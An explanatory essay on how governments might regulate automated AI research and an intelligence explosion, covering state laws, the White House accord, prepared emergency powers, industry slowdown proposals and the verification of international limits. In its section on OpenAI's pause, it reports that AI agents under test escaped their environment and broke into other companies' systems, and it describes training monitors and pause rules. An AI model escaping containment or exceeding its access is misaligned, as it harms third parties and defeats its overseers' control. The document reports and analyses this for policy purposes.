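The fastest responses needed no new law. The day after Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG under an emergency power Congress had given it in 1932. It used the same power within days when markets seized up in March 2020, although Congress had since narrowed it so that the Fed could no longer rescue a single company.

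An intelligence explosion might give legislators much less to react to. The first sign could be a trend in an AI company's internal data, rather than queues at banks or crowded hospitals. Even with COVID-19, the US emergency law came two months after the country's first confirmed case in 2020. If governments wait for equally visible damage from AI, they will respond quickly only after the AI that caused it is already operating.

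### The rules in December 2026

Existing AI laws mostly concern products, but AI that does AI research can have large effects before anyone outside the company uses it.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out about AI used inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Large developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Figures on how much research AI does or how fast AI is improving |
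| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same figures |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | A way to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including assessing the risk of losing control of them | The Act mainly concerns models on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers purely internal ones |
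| China's interim rules, in force | Providers of public services control content and, in some cases, pass a security assessment | AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public |

Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. California's SB 53 doesn't specify the indicators, so a company could comply fully while AI took over all of its research, and the state might learn only that the company considered the risk acceptable.

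Quarterly reports would be frequent enough at today's pace, but they would have to become more frequent as progress accelerated. In the 17-month case, software would improve about 16-fold between a report in month 14 and the next one in month 17.

The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the plan centers on independent audits and internal controls, and that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

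On December 3, the companies set deadlines for these commitments. According to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), they have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. By January 31, they are to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether the companies are keeping their promises. Nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor. If automated AI research isn't among them, the accord will do little about an intelligence explosion.

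The accord came ten weeks after the July security incident that alarmed the industry. That is close to emergency speed by the standards of the table, but the companies can withdraw from the accord.

Congress may do more in 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong legislation on AI had become much more likely. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

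China can write rules faster than the United States or the EU because a government agency can issue them without a long parliamentary process. In 2023 it took four months. The Chinese government has also called for a world organization for AI cooperation. But its rules so far mostly cover content, labeling and security, not the pace of research. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) saw no sign in September that anyone in China shared American executives' second thoughts.

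### Powers prepared in advance

Because normal policymaking would be too slow, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their powers now and activate them when evidence of benefits and risks appears. The Fed's lending power works this way.

Governments would first need to see what is happening inside AI companies, which would have to report standard figures to them and to outside auditors. These could include the share of research contributions that come from AI, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and how companies divide spending among human staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending breakdown would greatly improve estimates of the returns to research effort. Companies would also report incidents involving the AI they use internally and how they decide to give it more responsibility. Outside inspectors could work inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator's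 inspectors do at power plants.

The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could require safety measures before a company expands its automated research, or limit how fast AI's abilities may increase. It could arrange with data centers in advance how to pause particular research jobs, and require some automated research to run on computers with no outside connection. It could also use tax breaks or grants of compute to direct AI toward safety research and neglected diseases. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

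The third is to prepare for the consequences. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises or a loss of control over AI. They would also learn to use AI in their own work and strengthen defenses against biological attacks. Chan and colleagues illustrate the urgency with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. Citizens and courts would need protections too, because a government with superhuman AI and few human employees could more easily ignore them.

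The weakest part of the plan is the trigger for government action. Chan and colleagues concede that it is tricky to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one, and leave this to future work. METR's estimates of how much AI had sped up AI progress at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a law had allowed a government to act once the pace doubled, Anthropic could have argued that the threshold was still far away, while a regulator argued that the company had passed it months before. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now share data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree about how to measure it and when to slow down.

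A simpler trigger might work better, even if it is cruder. A government could, for example, require companies to notify it when AI first completes a whole research project without human help, or when AI's share of research work passes a fixed percentage. This would leave companies less to dispute, though they would still argue about borderline cases.

### Reasons not to hurry

If society adopts AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have years to observe its effects before they have to act. Chan and colleagues accept that adoption could be slow. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does in most other fields, and even superhuman AI would need time to run experiments and build supply chains. But slow adoption in the rest of society would not give governments more time to respond to what happens inside an AI company.

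Rules written early can also fail to cover the models they should, as the first draft of the AI Act did. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a company could match a model at that threshold three years later with a twenty-seventh of the compute. The law would still cover the biggest models, but not smaller ones as capable as those legislators meant to regulate.

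The risk of abuse is harder to fix with better drafting. Chan and colleagues point out that a government that can slow AI research could slow it at every company except one it favors. Officials would also be tempted to use an emergency power over the world's most valuable technology for reasons unrelated to safety. Such a power should therefore expire unless legislators renew it, and courts should be able to review each use. These protections would delay the government's response somewhat, but far less than writing a new law during a crisis would.

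Delay also does harm. If a one-year pause meant that AI found a cure for a disease a year later, people would die in that year whom the cure could have saved. This is a good argument against a long pause with no purpose, but a weaker one against collecting data, which would hardly delay anything.

AI could make governments faster too. It can already summarize thousands of public comments in an afternoon or check a draft law for contradictions. But if drafting and analysis took up 9 of the AI Act's 39 months, the Act would still have taken 30 months even if AI had done that work instantly, because most of the time went into bargaining. Anthropic similarly argues that greater intelligence wouldn't let a country hold elections earlier than its constitution allows. AI would be more helpful in carrying out plans that legislators have already approved.

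### What the companies have proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, so that safety research and society could catch up. It expected to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change which company was in the lead.

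A month later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since no company or country wants to slow down alone, but it does not ask for the slowdown itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said around the same time that AI development might have to be paced so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

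In September, Pachocki (2026) went further, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

Pachocki also thinks OpenAI has to automate AI research to stay at the frontier, and that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular. Somebody can dislike a race and still believe that dropping out would make things worse, so the position isn't quite a contradiction. But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

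On September 12, Amodei published a detailed plan, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general idea. Berkowitz reports that Amodei warned rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, and California needed twice that long for SB 53.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan that would give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops to watch safety practices from the inside. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The leading companies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from democratic governments. The last step would be agreements with authoritarian governments such as China's.

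Critics doubt that the AI companies' calls for a slowdown are sincere. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls were a bid to have regulation written in their favor. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

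OpenAI's public position has changed since then, or at least become clearer. *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026) lists the Massachusetts audits, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois among the measures OpenAI supports. Lehane also asks Congress for mandatory national rules and common measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, and admits that OpenAI previously declined to endorse some of the California bills it now backs. Lobbying records over the next year will be better evidence of OpenAI's position than these statements.

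The companies' proposals resemble those of Chan and colleagues partly because they come from some of the same people. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark both co-wrote the Chan paper, and Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's June proposal.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has tried a small slowdown of its own. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to secure its research computers and extend its monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

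In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development for safety reasons. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after the pause began.

OpenAI's data show how hard it is to slow AI research by restricting one part of it. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply when the pause began, while teams adapted to the new security rules. On August 7, OpenAI added a restriction on Astra alone, because early tests suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, OpenAI reports, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which implies that total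 use fell by only about 2%.

The rule restricted where Astra could run, not how much research OpenAI did, so the researchers weren't evading it. But a government that restricted only the most dangerous model would probably get the same result, because work on other models can produce better algorithms that the company can later apply to the restricted one. To slow research as a whole, a rule would have to cover the total compute a company uses for research, or specify what the company may use the freed chips for, most obviously safety research.

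OpenAI's new monitoring system is also a small example of a power prepared in advance. Automated monitors watch the models during training and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Nobody has to negotiate the rule during the emergency. However, the monitoring uses a considerable amount of compute, roughly 20% of the compute being monitored, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI to follow the procedure.

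### Verifying a slowdown between countries

A slowdown in the United States alone could last only until the country lost its lead. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones and halved their speed while the Chinese companies continued at full pace, the lead would be gone in a year. The Americans would have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve. Amodei accepts this limit. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line, telling reporters that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

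Chinese officials could say the same about the Americans. Neither side can safely promise to slow down unless it can check on the other. Anthropic explains that checking is harder for AI than for missiles because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses can also serve ordinary customers. A country that cheats successfully might gain a decisive lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

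Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy a whole class of missiles, as proof that rivals can verify difficult agreements. The treaty took effect in 1988, six and a half years after talks began, and it built on decades of earlier arms control. Its inspectors also had an easier job than inspectors of AI would have, because they could count the missiles.

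Large data centers are about as hard to hide as missiles. They take many months to build, use as much electricity as a city and show up on satellite images. Inspectors could estimate how many chips a country is running, but couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research. OpenAI's experience in August suggests this difference matters a great deal, since its total chip use hardly changed while what it used the chips for changed a lot. To see how chips are being used, inspectors would need access to the data centers' records, or devices on the chips that report the type of work without revealing company secrets.

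Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks each side would give up relatively little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War limits on missiles left the United States and the Soviet Union able to deter an attack.

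The logic is sound, but a speed limit may be the hardest kind of limit to verify. METR had the cooperation of Anthropic's staff and still couldn't determine how much the company's progress had sped up. A Chinese inspector in California, or an American one in Hangzhou, would get much less help. A cap on the chips each country may use for AI research would give inspectors something to count, though it would be a cruder limit because better software would keep increasing what those chips can do. Verifying a cap would still require tools that don't exist yet, which governments could fund now without first deciding whether they will ever want a slowdown.
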